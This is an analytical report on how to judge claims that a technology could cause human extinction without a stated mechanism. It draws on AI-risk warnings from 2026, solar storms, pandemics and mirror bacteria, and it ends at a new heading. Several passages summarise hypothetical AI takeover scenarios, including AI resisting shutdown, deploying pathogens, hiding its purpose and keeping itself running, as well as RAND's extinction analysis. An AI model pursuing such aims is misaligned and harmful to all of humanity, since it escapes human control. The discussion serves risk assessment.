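# Technological catastrophe scenarios with no known mechanism, and how they are assessed

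## What a stand-in mechanism is and what it does in an argument

Some people warn that a technology could kill everyone alive but do not explain how. Instead of a cause, they name a disaster that listeners already know, such as a solar flare or a pandemic, and often add "or something". The named disaster is a stand-in for a cause that nobody has identified. Such arguments can concern particle accelerators, electricity grids, medical implants or engineered organisms, and the most public recent ones concern artificial intelligence. They are hard to assess because assessors usually check a hazard by tracing the steps from its cause to the harm, which requires an identified cause.

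### "How exactly?" in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic after four months there and an earlier job at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Axios published both posts in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), and its editors noted that warnings this vague were impossible to verify or assess.

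The complaint was fair as far as the posts went. Coxon wrote that future systems could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources", as quoted in *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), but did not explain how these abilities would kill people. Hubinger worried that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, a system more capable than any human, but did not say how anyone would die either.

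In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Axios asked, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" and summarised what experts generally fear: people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, or a rogue system that copies itself, resists shutdown and attacks infrastructure. Coxon gave a similar answer on CNN. According to i24NEWS's *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns*, he described autonomous agents breaching critical infrastructure and producing biological weapons, and added that today's models are not clever enough to do it. Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026) listed five scenarios from least to most probable, and the list in Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* included engineered pandemics and nuclear miscalculation.

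Amrith Ramkumar, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who had interviewed Coxon, gave a looser answer in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). Ramkumar described models that train themselves, learn to reject human commands, and then direct "drone swarms or robots or whatever the case might be". The phrase, which is Ramkumar's and not Coxon's, is a clear example of a stand-in because it gives two familiar images and then leaves room for any other mechanism.

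Another response is to decline the question on principle. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, did this in an interview with Konstantin Kisin, transcribed by The Singju Post. Asked how AI would destroy humanity, Yampolskiy replied that this amounted to asking how he himself would do it, whereas a superintelligent system could come up with weapons and poisons that no human has thought of.

Some critics focused on questions other than the mechanism. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called Coxon's post vague and short of proof, but complained mainly that it lacked advice on what to do about the danger. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, tried to work out which machines Hubinger meant and concluded that they were AI agents that run for days without supervision and have hacking tools. Newport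 doubts that such agents could become superintelligent on their own. Even if Newport's guess about the machines is right, it identifies where the trouble would begin but doesn't explain how it would lead to eight billion deaths.

### The four links of a mechanism

In this report, a mechanism is the causal chain from a technology or event to the deaths it causes. It has four links: what starts it, how it reaches people, how it kills them, and why nobody survives. An identified mechanism is one described in enough detail to check each link against evidence.

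The answers of September 2026 filled these links unevenly. Most covered the start, usually with an AI that improves itself until its makers lose control of it. Breached infrastructure partly explains reach, and biological weapons supply a way of killing. Hardly anyone addressed the last link, what happens to the survivors, which separates the claim these people made from a claim about a very large disaster. *AI 2027*, a speculative scenario published in 2025, does fill that link, at least in fiction. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* mentions Coxon's admiration for it. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, an AI infects nearly everyone with engineered pathogens, activates them, and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines. One can doubt every step of that story.

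A mechanism may be missing from a claim for different reasons, and a listener cannot tell from the claim alone which one applies. The mechanism may be unstated, meaning that the speaker has an account but has not given it. Coxon's post is an example, since Coxon produced at least part of an account once CNN asked. The speaker may also be withholding the mechanism deliberately. Some people who write about AI risk keep their most detailed scenarios private for fear that somebody would carry them out. Or the mechanism may be unknown, meaning that someone claims it exists but nobody, including the speaker, can describe it. Yampolskiy's answer is of this kind.

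If a speaker has a mechanism in mind but hasn't stated it, asking again is enough to bring it out. A speaker who is deliberately withholding a mechanism can show it in confidence to someone competent to judge it, and refusing to do even that is some reason to suspect that there is nothing to show. If the mechanism is unknown, neither step helps, and supporting the claim requires some general reason to expect that a cause will be found.

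Extinction means that every human dies, whereas even a vast catastrophe leaves some people alive. People mix the two in public statements, sometimes within a sentence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the same week, expects humanity to lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and wrote that "most people could die", which is a claim about catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, which quotes Christiano, uses "doom" as a catch-all for several paths. In Scientific American, a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, recounts that he and his colleagues excluded societal collapse and asked only whether an AI could kill every human if it tried. They concluded that this would be very hard but did not rule it out.

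Finally, a percentage can be either a frequency or a credence. A frequency is measured, such as the number of implants per thousand that fail in a year. A credence is a degree of belief, which can't be counted from records, especially for an event that would leave no one to keep them. Hubinger's figure is a credence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gives an example in which a credence was reasonable even though the feared event was impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of its builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened. Bostrom still counts it as a risk at the time, because people who did not yet know this had some reason to give it a probability above zero and had to act on what they knew. A speaker's sincere 10% is therefore not evidence that a working mechanism exists,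 unless the speaker can also say what the 10% is based on.

### An invented case: the implant

Suppose nearly everyone on Earth carries the same powered implant, which regulates the heartbeat. A speaker says that a solar flare, a pandemic or something could kill all the carriers at once, and concludes that the implant could cause human extinction.

Solar flares and pandemics both happen, so the first step in either story is easy to accept. Connecting the event to the implant is harder. Solar storms drive electric currents through conductors the length of power lines, so the speaker must explain how one would disturb a device a few centimetres across. A virus spreads from person to person whether or not they have implants, so the speaker must explain what role the implant plays. Perhaps it weakens the immune system. In the solar story, the heart then stops because the device stops, while in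 the virus story an infection kills a body that the device has made vulnerable.

So the two named disasters have no causal step in common after the start. Both are sudden and very large, like the outcome the speaker already has in mind. When someone lists several disasters that would have to work in quite different ways, they probably chose them for their size, not because anyone has worked out how the technology in question could cause any of them.

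Then there is the last link, where arithmetic is enough. If 10% of 8 billion people have no implant, 800 million survive even if every carrier drops dead in the same minute. Raise the coverage to 99.9% and 8 million survive. In general, with a population *N*, a share *c* who carry the implant and a share *f* of carriers who die, the number of survivors is

*N* × (1 − *c* × *f*).

For that number to fall below one person, the product *c* × *f* has to come within about one part in eight billion of 1. No device will reach that level, because newborns do not have it yet, some people refuse surgery, and some units have a different battery. The extinction claim therefore needs a further link that kills the people without implants. A defender might propose that farming and medicine collapse when nine people in ten die. This second mechanism also has to reach everyone, including people who grow their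 own food and have never depended on a hospital.

The arithmetic removes only the claim of extinction from the speaker's conclusion. It leaves open whether the rest is true, so it doesn't show that the implant is safe. Seven billion deaths would be by far the worst event in human history, and a regulator who heard a credible case for that outcome would not wait for the extinction argument to be completed.

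### Four roles for the named disaster

The speaker may be using the phrase "a solar flare" for any of four purposes, and may not have decided which.

| Role of the flare | What the speaker has to defend | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Causes of this general kind exist, and the flare is a fair specimen | Evidence against the kind as a whole |
| Lower-bound example | The flare would really do it, through all four links | A break in any one link |
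| Trigger for a shared weakness | The implant has a flaw that some event could expose | An inspection that finds no such flaw |
| Placeholder for any cause | There is a general reason to expect some cause or other | Only an attack on that general reason |

An illustration helps the listener picture a claim that is broader than the example. Bostrom openly uses illustrations in discussing physics experiments that might destroy the planet. Bostrom grants that the examples, such as a miniature black hole that swallows the Earth, seem impossible on the best current theories, and calls them "merely illustrations of the general case". The general case is that physicists keep discovering strange phenomena, and some they have not yet discovered could pose a realistic danger. Proving that such black holes cannot form therefore does little to weaken the argument. Ruling out one example after another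 weakens it more, because if every known example turns out to be harmless, there may be no dangerous phenomena of this kind.

A speaker who offers a lower-bound example makes a much bolder claim. The speaker describes one method to show that at least one route exists, and assumes that a cleverer agent would find better ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, has used a story about nanotechnology in this way. Anyone who argues this way has to defend the engineering details, because if any step of the method fails, the example no longer establishes a lower bound. Replying that the method was only the least of the possibilities does not help, because that reply assumes the better routes exist, which the example was meant to make believable.

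When a stand-in mechanism serves as a trigger, the argument focuses on a weakness in what the disaster strikes. The weakness is shared if almost everyone has it because they use or depend on the same thing. For example, if every implant uses one chip design with a known fault, it hardly matters whether a flare, a software update or a bad batch of batteries sets off the fault. A speaker can know little about the trigger and still have a strong case, provided the fault is real and widespread.

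A speaker who mentions a solar flare as a placeholder makes no claim about flares. "A solar flare or something" then means "something", and the speaker includes the flare because an example makes the sentence sound better. This need not be dishonest, and the general reason behind the claim may be a good one. But the example adds no support, and a listener who becomes more convinced because flares are real has been misled, even if the speaker didn't intend it.

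### The substitution test

A named mechanism is usually a stand-in if the speaker would remain just as confident of a catastrophe after engineers proved the mechanism harmless, for example by showing that no solar flare of any strength could affect the implant.

Suppose a speaker thinks there is a 20% chance that something will kill all the carriers. If the speaker reached that figure by considering possible routes, it might consist of 15 points for flares and 5 for everything else. Once the engineers have ruled out flares, the estimate should fall to about 5%. If it stays at 20%, it never depended on flares, and it would have been more accurate to leave them out.

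A speaker whose estimate doesn't change may still have a good argument, however, because this test alone doesn't distinguish a trigger from a placeholder. In both cases, the speaker can drop the flare and stay just as confident. A second substitution distinguishes them. Suppose the engineers take the implant apart and show that it has no common fault and that each maker uses a different design. Anyone who was worried about a shared weakness should then give up most of that worry. Someone who still says 20% is using both the flare and the implant as placeholders, and the discussion should turn to whatever general belief about technology supports that estimate.

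A named disaster often starts as a lower-bound example and becomes a placeholder under questioning. The speaker describes a route to catastrophe, a critic shows that one step fails, and the speaker replies that the details never mattered. Sometimes that is true, but then the listener is entitled to withdraw any confidence that the details had added. The reported CNN interview does not settle whether Coxon's estimate would change if virologists could show that no engineered pathogen can kill everyone. Knowing this would reveal more about the argument than a longer list of weapons would.

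### A trigger that came: the corn blight of 1970

Most shared weaknesses in this literature are hypothetical, but American corn had a real one. To produce hybrid seed, growers have to stop one parent line from pollinating itself, and for decades they paid crews to pull off the tassels by hand. Seed companies then adopted a breeding line from Texas with an inherited trait that left the plants without working pollen. This saved a great deal of labour, and by 1970 roughly 85% of the corn planted in the United States carried the trait.

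The same trait made the plants acutely sensitive to a toxin from one strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. In 1970 that strain spread north from the Gulf states through a warm, wet summer. Farmers lost about 15% of the national crop, and far more in parts of the South. Corn without the trait suffered much less damage. Seed producers went back to pulling tassels, and the epidemic ended within a couple of seasons.

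An agronomist in 1965 could have warned that a blight, a rust "or something" might destroy a large part of the corn crop, because so much of it now shared one trait. The warning would have been right, even though it identified no trigger. More importantly, other people could have checked it without knowing the trigger, by growing plants with and without the trait side by side and exposing them to whatever diseases were around. Researchers in the Philippines had in fact reported in the early 1960s that corn with this trait suffered badly from leaf blight. A claim about a shared weakness has a great advantage over a claim about "something", because it can be tested before anything has gone wrong.

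The case also shows that a widespread weakness can cause much less than a total loss. 85% of the crop was susceptible and 15% was lost, so fewer than one susceptible plant in five was destroyed, even if all the damage was to those plants. Dry weather protected many fields that had the trait. The reach link in the implant case raises the same issue, because a flaw in every device does not mean that the trigger reaches every device.

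### Placeholders in the open: Bostrom's urn and his list

The best-known argument built on an unspecified invention is also Bostrom's, from the 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody has drawn one yet.

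Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining a different history of physics, in a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". Real nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large industrial effort can supply. In the thought experiment, anyone can release the energy of the atom by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not control the ingredients, and a few people in every million would be enough to ruin one city after another.

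Bostrom's easy nukes fail the substitution test by design, because physics does not allow them. This does not weaken his argument, which is that nobody in the early 1930s could have known beforehand whether they would be possible. As a description of what might come out of the urn, the glass-and-metal bomb is a placeholder for some invention nobody can name. Bostrom is more specific in the rest of the paper, where he argues that the present world is vulnerable because states can neither watch everyone closely enough to stop a lone attacker nor reliably cooperate with each other. A critic can examine that claim without identifying a black ball. The paper also sets its threshold below extinction, counting the death of at least 15% of the world's population as the devastation of civilisation. Anyone who cites the urn in support of human extinction therefore has to argue separately for the step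 from devastation to extinction.

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom sorts the ways humanity's future could be lost into four categories, and in each he includes a placeholder called "Something unforeseen", without describing a mechanism. Philosophers call this kind of entry, which covers all causes not otherwise listed, the catch-all hypothesis. Bostrom includes it because it would be foolish to feel sure that people have already thought of every serious risk. Among the sudden disasters, which he ranks roughly by probability without firmly asserting the order, it is seventh of eleven, ahead of natural disease and asteroid impact. That ranking is a substantive judgement, because the reason for including the entry does not by itself support placing it above hazards that kill in known ways.

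This paper also mentions solar flares, in its entry for unforeseen hazards. Bostrom uses them as an example of a hazard that doesn't belong there, because people have foreseen it, and that is too unlikely to end humanity to deserve its own entry. He does list naturally occurring disease separately. The implant speaker's phrase, "a solar flare, a pandemic or something", therefore combines a danger that Bostrom dismissed, one that he listed, and one that is unspecified.

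## Solar storms and pandemics as identified mechanisms

Bostrom could dismiss solar flares in one line because astronomers already understood them fairly well in 2002, and astronomers have learned much more since. Biologists have a long record of pandemics. Anyone can therefore trace the two disasters the implant speaker named through all four links, from what starts them to what happens to the survivors.

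### From the Sun to a transformer

"Solar flare" is often used loosely for up to three things that a single eruption can produce. The Sun's equator rotates faster than its poles, which tangles its magnetic field until the field lines snap into a simpler arrangement and release their stored energy. Part of that energy leaves as a flash of light, ultraviolet and X-rays, which is the flare proper and reaches Earth in eight minutes. The eruption may also accelerate protons to very high speeds, and it may throw out a coronal mass ejection, a cloud of magnetised gas that weighs up to ten billion tonnes and takes between fifteen hours and five days to arrive. Wismayer, in *The Unseen Fury Of Solar Storms*, borrows a comparison from solar physicists, who liken the flare to the flash of a cannon and the cloud to the cannonball.

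Electricity grids have to worry about the cannonball. If the cloud's magnetic field points the opposite way to Earth's, the two fields join and energy pours into electric currents high in the atmosphere. Those currents fluctuate, the magnetic field at ground level fluctuates with them, and a changing magnetic field creates an electric field in the ground. The voltage *V* along a conductor is roughly the strength of that field, *E*, times the conductor's length, *L*:

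*V* ≈ *E* × *L*.

A field of 5 volts per kilometre would produce 1,500 volts along a 300-kilometre power line but 0.25 millivolts across a five-centimetre implant.

The voltage drives a slow, almost steady current through the line and into the transformers at each end. Transformers work on alternating current, which magnetises their iron cores first one way and then the other. The extra current pushes the magnetism to one side, so the core saturates (can hold no more magnetism) during half of every cycle. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (2026) reports that the transformer then heats up, distorts the current it passes on, and draws more reactive power, which the grid needs to hold its voltage up.

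A solar storm can collapse a power grid within minutes or cause its transformers to fail gradually. In March 1989, Quebec's grid ran out of voltage support and collapsed in 93 seconds, leaving 6 million customers without power for about nine hours. Yet the utility, Hydro-Québec, put the damage to its equipment at only about $6.5 million, according to *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions* (2025). In South Africa in 2003, a much weaker storm lasted for days without bringing the grid down, but twelve transformers failed over the following months, according to a US energy regulator's Senate testimony, reported in Power Magazine's *Expert*.

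A sudden voltage collapse looks worse than gradual transformer damage but does less lasting harm, because a line that has tripped off no longer overheats its transformers. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, judged voltage instability or collapse to be the most likely result of a severe solar storm (NERC, 2012).

### How large and how often

The Carrington storm of September 1859 is still the benchmark for severe solar storms. It made telegraph equipment spark and lit up the sky as far south as El Salvador, but there were no power grids for it to damage. In May 2024, a storm reached the top of the official scale for the first time in two decades. The North American grid stayed stable, according to the consultancy TRC, but some farms had to stop planting because their satellite positioning failed.

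Written records are too short to show how severe a solar storm can get, but tree rings provide a longer record. When fast protons from the Sun hit the atmosphere, they produce radiocarbon, which trees absorb as they grow. In 2012, researchers studying a Japanese cedar found a jump in radiocarbon around the year 774, which implied a burst of production nearly four times what cosmic rays normally produce in a year. They first suspected an exploding star, but other teams compared the radiocarbon with two other isotopes in ice cores and found proportions that matched particles from the Sun. Vasilyev, Krivova and Usoskin (2026), in *Linking Solar Magnetism, Extreme Solar Particle Events and Stellar Superflares*, count seven confirmed events of this kind in 15,000 years, and two candidates. The strongest, in 12350 BC, exceeded the one in 774 by only 18%, which they interpret as a likely upper limit,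 although seven events are a small sample from which to infer one.

Nobody alive in 774 seems to have noticed the particles, because Earth's magnetic field and atmosphere shielded them. This is strong evidence that a solar storm would not kill people directly. In November 2025 the Sun produced the largest radiation event detectable at ground level in almost twenty years, which raised the radiation on a transatlantic flight by 43% (Lee, 2026, *Last Year's Monster Solar Storm*). Passengers receive so little radiation on a normal crossing that the increased dose was still small. Satellites lack this shielding, and Vasilyev and his co-authors expect that a repeat of 774 could destroy most of them at once.

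Other stars provide a third kind of evidence. *Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century* (Vasilyev, Reinhold and colleagues, Science, 2024) used four years of brightness records from the Kepler space telescope for 56,450 stars resembling the Sun, equivalent to watching one star for about 220,000 years. It reported 2,889 superflares and concluded that such a star produces a flare above 10³⁴ erg (10²⁷ joules) about once a century. That is perhaps 20 times the energy of the 1859 flare. Nobody has seen a flare that large on the Sun in some sixty years of space-age observation, but at one per century the chance of seeing none in that time is about 60%.

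"Sun-like stars produce superflares roughly once per century" acknowledges that the flaring stars may differ from the Sun in some way that the selection missed. About 30% of them have a companion star, which might have triggered the flare or been its source. An earlier study with stricter selection estimated one such flare every 6,000 years, and an extrapolation from the Sun's own X-ray record gives less than one every million years. The published rates differ by a factor of around ten thousand.

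A superflare of 10³⁴ erg poses less of an extinction risk than one might expect, since the Sun normally radiates that much energy every 2.6 seconds. A flare emits a larger share of its energy as ultraviolet, but the upper atmosphere absorbs the shortest wavelengths. A superflare also does not necessarily produce an equally large mass ejection or particle storm, because simulations of active stars suggest that strong magnetic fields can hold the gas back. If the Sun produced a superflare every century, tree rings should show traces of far more particle events than they do.

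### What broken transformers would lead to

A solar storm would kill people, if at all, by disabling machines they depend on. The first unknown is how many large transformers it would ruin. The United States has about 2,000 extra-high-voltage transformers. The Electricity Forum's *This Week's Solar Flare Illuminates the Grid's Vulnerability* restates an older worst-case estimate, in which a repeat of the 1921 storm damages or destroys well over 300 of them. Each is built to order, and a replacement takes from several months to two years.

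More recent modelling predicts milder effects. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (2024) combines models of the storm, transformer heating and the economy. In its results, a once-in-100-years storm cuts power to just over 4 million Americans, and a once-in-250-years storm cuts power to 5.7 million, at a cost of about $2 billion a day. The true numbers could be much higher, because the model covers only overheating and leaves out failures that cascade from one part of the grid to the next. Wismayer describes a 2016 Cambridge scenario whose most extreme version leaves up to 10 million people without power for 300 days.

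People would die in such an outage as hospitals ran out of generator fuel, water pumps stopped, and insulin spoiled. But ruined transformers would not destroy farmland, ships, or the grain stores of countries whose grids still worked, and more than 600 million people already live without electricity. A very large part of humanity is vulnerable, but not all of it, and nobody who studies solar storms professionally appears to have proposed a way for one to kill the rest.

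### Where "90% of Americans" came from

According to one much-quoted figure, up to 90% of Americans would die within about a year of losing the grid. The figure comes from members of a commission that Congress set up to study electromagnetic pulse (EMP), the burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded high above a country.

In July 2004, Lowell Wood, one of the commissioners, told a House committee that the population would shrink to the number that century-old technology could support. Roscoe Bartlett, the congressman questioning him, suggested a loss of two-thirds. In March 2005, Wood told a Senate subcommittee that an attack might kill 90% of the population, but in the same testimony he said the commission's own estimate for an outage of more than a year was tens of millions of deaths and "perhaps a great deal more".

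The best-known exchange is in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), the transcript of a July 2008 hearing. Bartlett described an unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which 90% of Americans are dead a year after an attack, and asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, the commission's chairman, had given no death toll in his opening statement. He replied, "We think that is in the correct range", and explained that the surviving 10% would be 30 million people, about as many as a rural economy could keep alive. In 2015 the former CIA director James Woolsey told senators that there were "essentially two estimates" of the death toll, two-thirds and 90%, and cited the commission's 2008 report.

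In *Millions of Americans Could Die*, published in The National Interest, Graham, Woolsey and their colleague Peter Pry deny sceptics' claim that the figure came from a novel. Wood had used 90% three years before the hearing, which supports their denial. But their own history of the figure does little to strengthen it, because every percentage they quote comes from spoken testimony. The passages they reproduce from the commission's written reports are vaguer, such as "many people may ultimately die".

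The percentages come from comparing populations. One picks a year before the country depended on electricity and counts everybody above that year's population as dead. The result depends on the year, and no year is obviously the right one. Graham's 30 million is roughly the American population of 1860, and it gives 90%. The National Interest article mentions 50 million in 1882, which gives 85% against today's 330 million, and 110 million in 1922, which gives two-thirds. The method may overstate the deaths, because the Americans of 1882 were not living at the limit of what their land could feed. It may also understate them because, as Wood pointed out, the horses and mules that pulled the ploughs in 1882 are gone.

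The testimony doesn't include a model of the steps in between. Such a model would have to estimate how much equipment fails, how fast engineers restore part of the supply, how much food arrives from abroad or by diesel truck, and how many people die in each month of shortage. The speakers assume a total, year-long loss and reason from there. The Electric Power Research Institute, which the utilities fund, instead expects local damage and a quick recovery, but Graham and his co-authors call its work "junk science".

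The figure of 90% of Americans is even weaker when applied to solar storms instead of nuclear weapons. Graham's account of the damage relied on the very fast component at the start of a nuclear pulse, which wrecks small electronics. In his account, the control units fail first, and the transformers they should have protected fail afterwards. A solar storm has no such component and resembles only the slow final part of the pulse. Even 90% of Americans would be less than 4% of humanity.

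### Pandemics and the people who stay away

A pandemic is a better candidate because it can reach people without machines. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that nearly all AI executives say privately that the AI risk that worries them most is a pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop. The same article cites a survey in which 272 researchers put the chance that AI's dangerous capabilities cause a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 at 12%, where "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Covid-19 exceeded both thresholds several times over, so the estimate is little help in judging the risk of extinction.

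*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) gives estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 1% to 5% of the world's population, and one estimate that diseases Europeans carried to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous population. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to cause human extinction by itself. The disease would have to infect nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it infected. Infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Experts disagree widely about engineered organisms. One pair of researchers calls the chance of extinction "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk at 1 in 30 this century.

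The survivor formula for implants, *N* × (1 − *c* × *f*), also applies to pandemics if *c* is the share of people infected and *f* is the share of the infected who die. If a disease infects all 8 billion people and kills 99.99% of them, 800,000 survive. If it kills everyone it infects but one person in a hundred avoids infection, 80 million survive. In these examples, isolation saves a hundred times as many people as incomplete lethality does.

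Survivors of the first disease are scattered, about a hundred in a city of a million, and most are surrounded by the dead. Those who escape the second are better placed to rebuild because they live together on islands and in remote settlements, with their families, tools and food supplies. This matters because a species can be doomed while some of its members are still alive. Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher who wrote the Scientific American article, says reviving humanity would take a few thousand people.

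### RAND's three cases

Vermeer's article summarises *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report he wrote with two colleagues, Lathrop and Moon. They set out to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They had reasoned that humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They looked for counterexamples in three areas, assuming in each that an AI was trying to kill everyone.

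Nuclear war failed as a counterexample. Even if an AI fired all of the world's warheads, a little over 12,000, at the places with the most to burn, they would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the planet's farmland.

Pathogens came closer, because the team judged that a combination of them could probably approach complete lethality and that an AI could spread them worldwide. The remaining obstacle was that communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would then have to find a way to reach them.

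The third case was deliberate climate change, or malicious geoengineering. Industry can make greenhouse gases that are far stronger than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and a few hundred megatons of them would leave no habitable refuge anywhere. Extra carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. This disaster is less familiar than a plague and is rarely used as a stand-in, but it would be harder to survive because nobody can quarantine themselves from the atmosphere. The least plausible step is the first, in which an AI would have to run an enormous chemical industry for long enough without anyone stopping it.

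The report also names four abilities that an AI would need in every case. It would have to acquire the goal of extinction, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep itself running after the people who maintain it had died. The report concludes that the attempt would fail without all four. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) took the main message to be that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present. That is a fair headline, but the geoengineering case comes close to refuting the team's starting hypothesis.

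The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that works on extinction risks, objected that the study should have asked whether an AI could take control, rather than whether it could cause extinction. Conquerors seldom kill everybody. In 1940, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The Observatory argued that an AI would likewise need only enough force to take control. It could then cause extinction, if it wanted to, by any method and over as many years as it took.

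This reply seriously weakens the pathogen result, because a community that can hold out for two years behind a closed harbour can't hold out for two hundred against an opponent that governs everything outside. But the reply works only if an AI could first come to govern, and that still has to be shown. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, and the Observatory doesn't explain what the equivalent of that army would be for an AI. Anyone who accepts the reply should therefore ask how an AI would gain that control rather than how many people a pathogen would spare, and data on nuclear stockpiles and lethality rates don't answer that question.

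### Mirror bacteria: a danger found on paper

In December 2024, an international group of scientists warned in Science about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things use only one form of each, such as right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. Chemists can already make single molecules of the opposite form, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of such molecules.

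RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) explains that immune systems, natural predators and most medicines are tuned to molecules of the normal handedness. They might therefore fail to recognise or attack a mirror bacterium, which could then spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants.

Measured against the four links, this mechanism is more complete than any in the public exchanges of September 2026. Someone would first have to build the organism. It would reach people through soil, water and other species as well as human contact, so closing a harbour would protect people less than it would against influenza. It would kill by causing infections that the body does not fight properly. The fourth link is less certain, because the warning describes very widespread lethal infection and ecological damage but doesn't show that no one would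 survive. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes the technology as not feasible today and, by some scientists' estimates, more than ten years away.

People had imagined mirror life long before they understood its dangers. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that some of the scientists who signed the warning about it had earlier worked towards creating it. As late as the early 2020s, then, a list of ways in which biology might devastate the world would probably have omitted mirror life, though Bostrom's entry for "something unforeseen" would have covered it. This supports keeping such an entry, but only modestly, because it is a single hazard that has not materialised, and biologists found it by working through known chemistry and immunology, without needing a superior intelligence.

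The follow-up has been unusually orderly. The signatories arranged meetings to examine their own argument, and the National Academies held a workshop and published its proceedings in 2026. In July of that year, RAND issued its strategy for preventing mirror life. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published at the same time, still calls mirror life hypothetical.

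### What identification makes possible

Once someone has described a mechanism, others can estimate how often it operates. Physicists know what traces a solar storm leaves, so they can look for evidence in tree rings, telegraph records from 1859, and the stars observed by the Kepler telescope. Their estimates may differ by a factor of ten thousand, as they do for superflares, but astronomers can investigate the causes, such as the choice of which stars to include. When a scenario has no known mechanism, researchers don't know what evidence to look for.

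Assessors can also look for an upper limit on a risk. Astronomers have found and tracked about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and on that basis ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the chance that one will hit Earth this century at 1 in 120,000. Such limits can change. YubaNet's *Extreme solar storms can hit Earth harder than thought* (2026) describes work at the University of Alaska Fairbanks which suggests that scientists may have underestimated how strongly Earth's magnetic field reacts to intense storms. If so, grid planners who relied on the old figures would have to raise their worst case by a known amount.

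A described mechanism can turn out to be wrong. An exploding star was a plausible explanation for the radiocarbon spike of 774 until isotope measurements ruled it out. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, several signatories of the mirror-life warning say they want the work to stop "unless compelling evidence emerges" that the bacteria would not pose unacceptable risks, so their critics know what would change their minds. Immunologists can look for such evidence by studying how the body responds to single mirror molecules, without building a bacterium.

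Knowing how a solar storm causes damage lets engineers design protection against it. The current that harms a transformer enters through its ground connection, so they can block it there. The physicist Richard Garwin told the Senate in 2015 that a blocking device cost roughly $100,000 and that about 200 American transformers were critical, which puts the cost of protecting them all at about $20 million. A single replacement transformer costs $7 million. NERC already requires utilities to assess on paper how their systems would handle a once-in-a-century storm, and Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) presents a system that predicts, 30 to 60 minutes before a storm arrives, where damage is likely. *Preparing for the Next Carrington* (2026) quotes an estimate that better forecasts and a tougher grid would cut the cost to Britain of a once-in-a-century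 storm from £15.9 billion to £0.9 billion.

With mirror bacteria, the mechanism points to a different remedy, which is to prevent anyone from building the organism. Micah Hanks, the editor of The Debrief, quotes the scientists' technical report as saying that releasing mirror viruses to attack escaped mirror bacteria would have "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm. The signatories believe that nobody is trying to build mirror bacteria at present. RAND advises the United States to work with China and other scientific powers, because an effort limited to allies could provoke the competition it is meant to avoid. It also recommends doing this openly, since the materials and skills are too widespread for secrecy to work.

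## The argument that a capable enough agent will find a way

Biologists found the danger of mirror bacteria by following chemistry they already understood. The main argument for taking unknown mechanisms seriously is that an agent far more capable than people could find dangers that people would not find this way. Yampolskiy relied on this argument when he declined to explain how a superintelligence would kill us. Someone who argues this way describes the agent that would choose the mechanism but does not specify the mechanism.

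### Predicting the result without the moves

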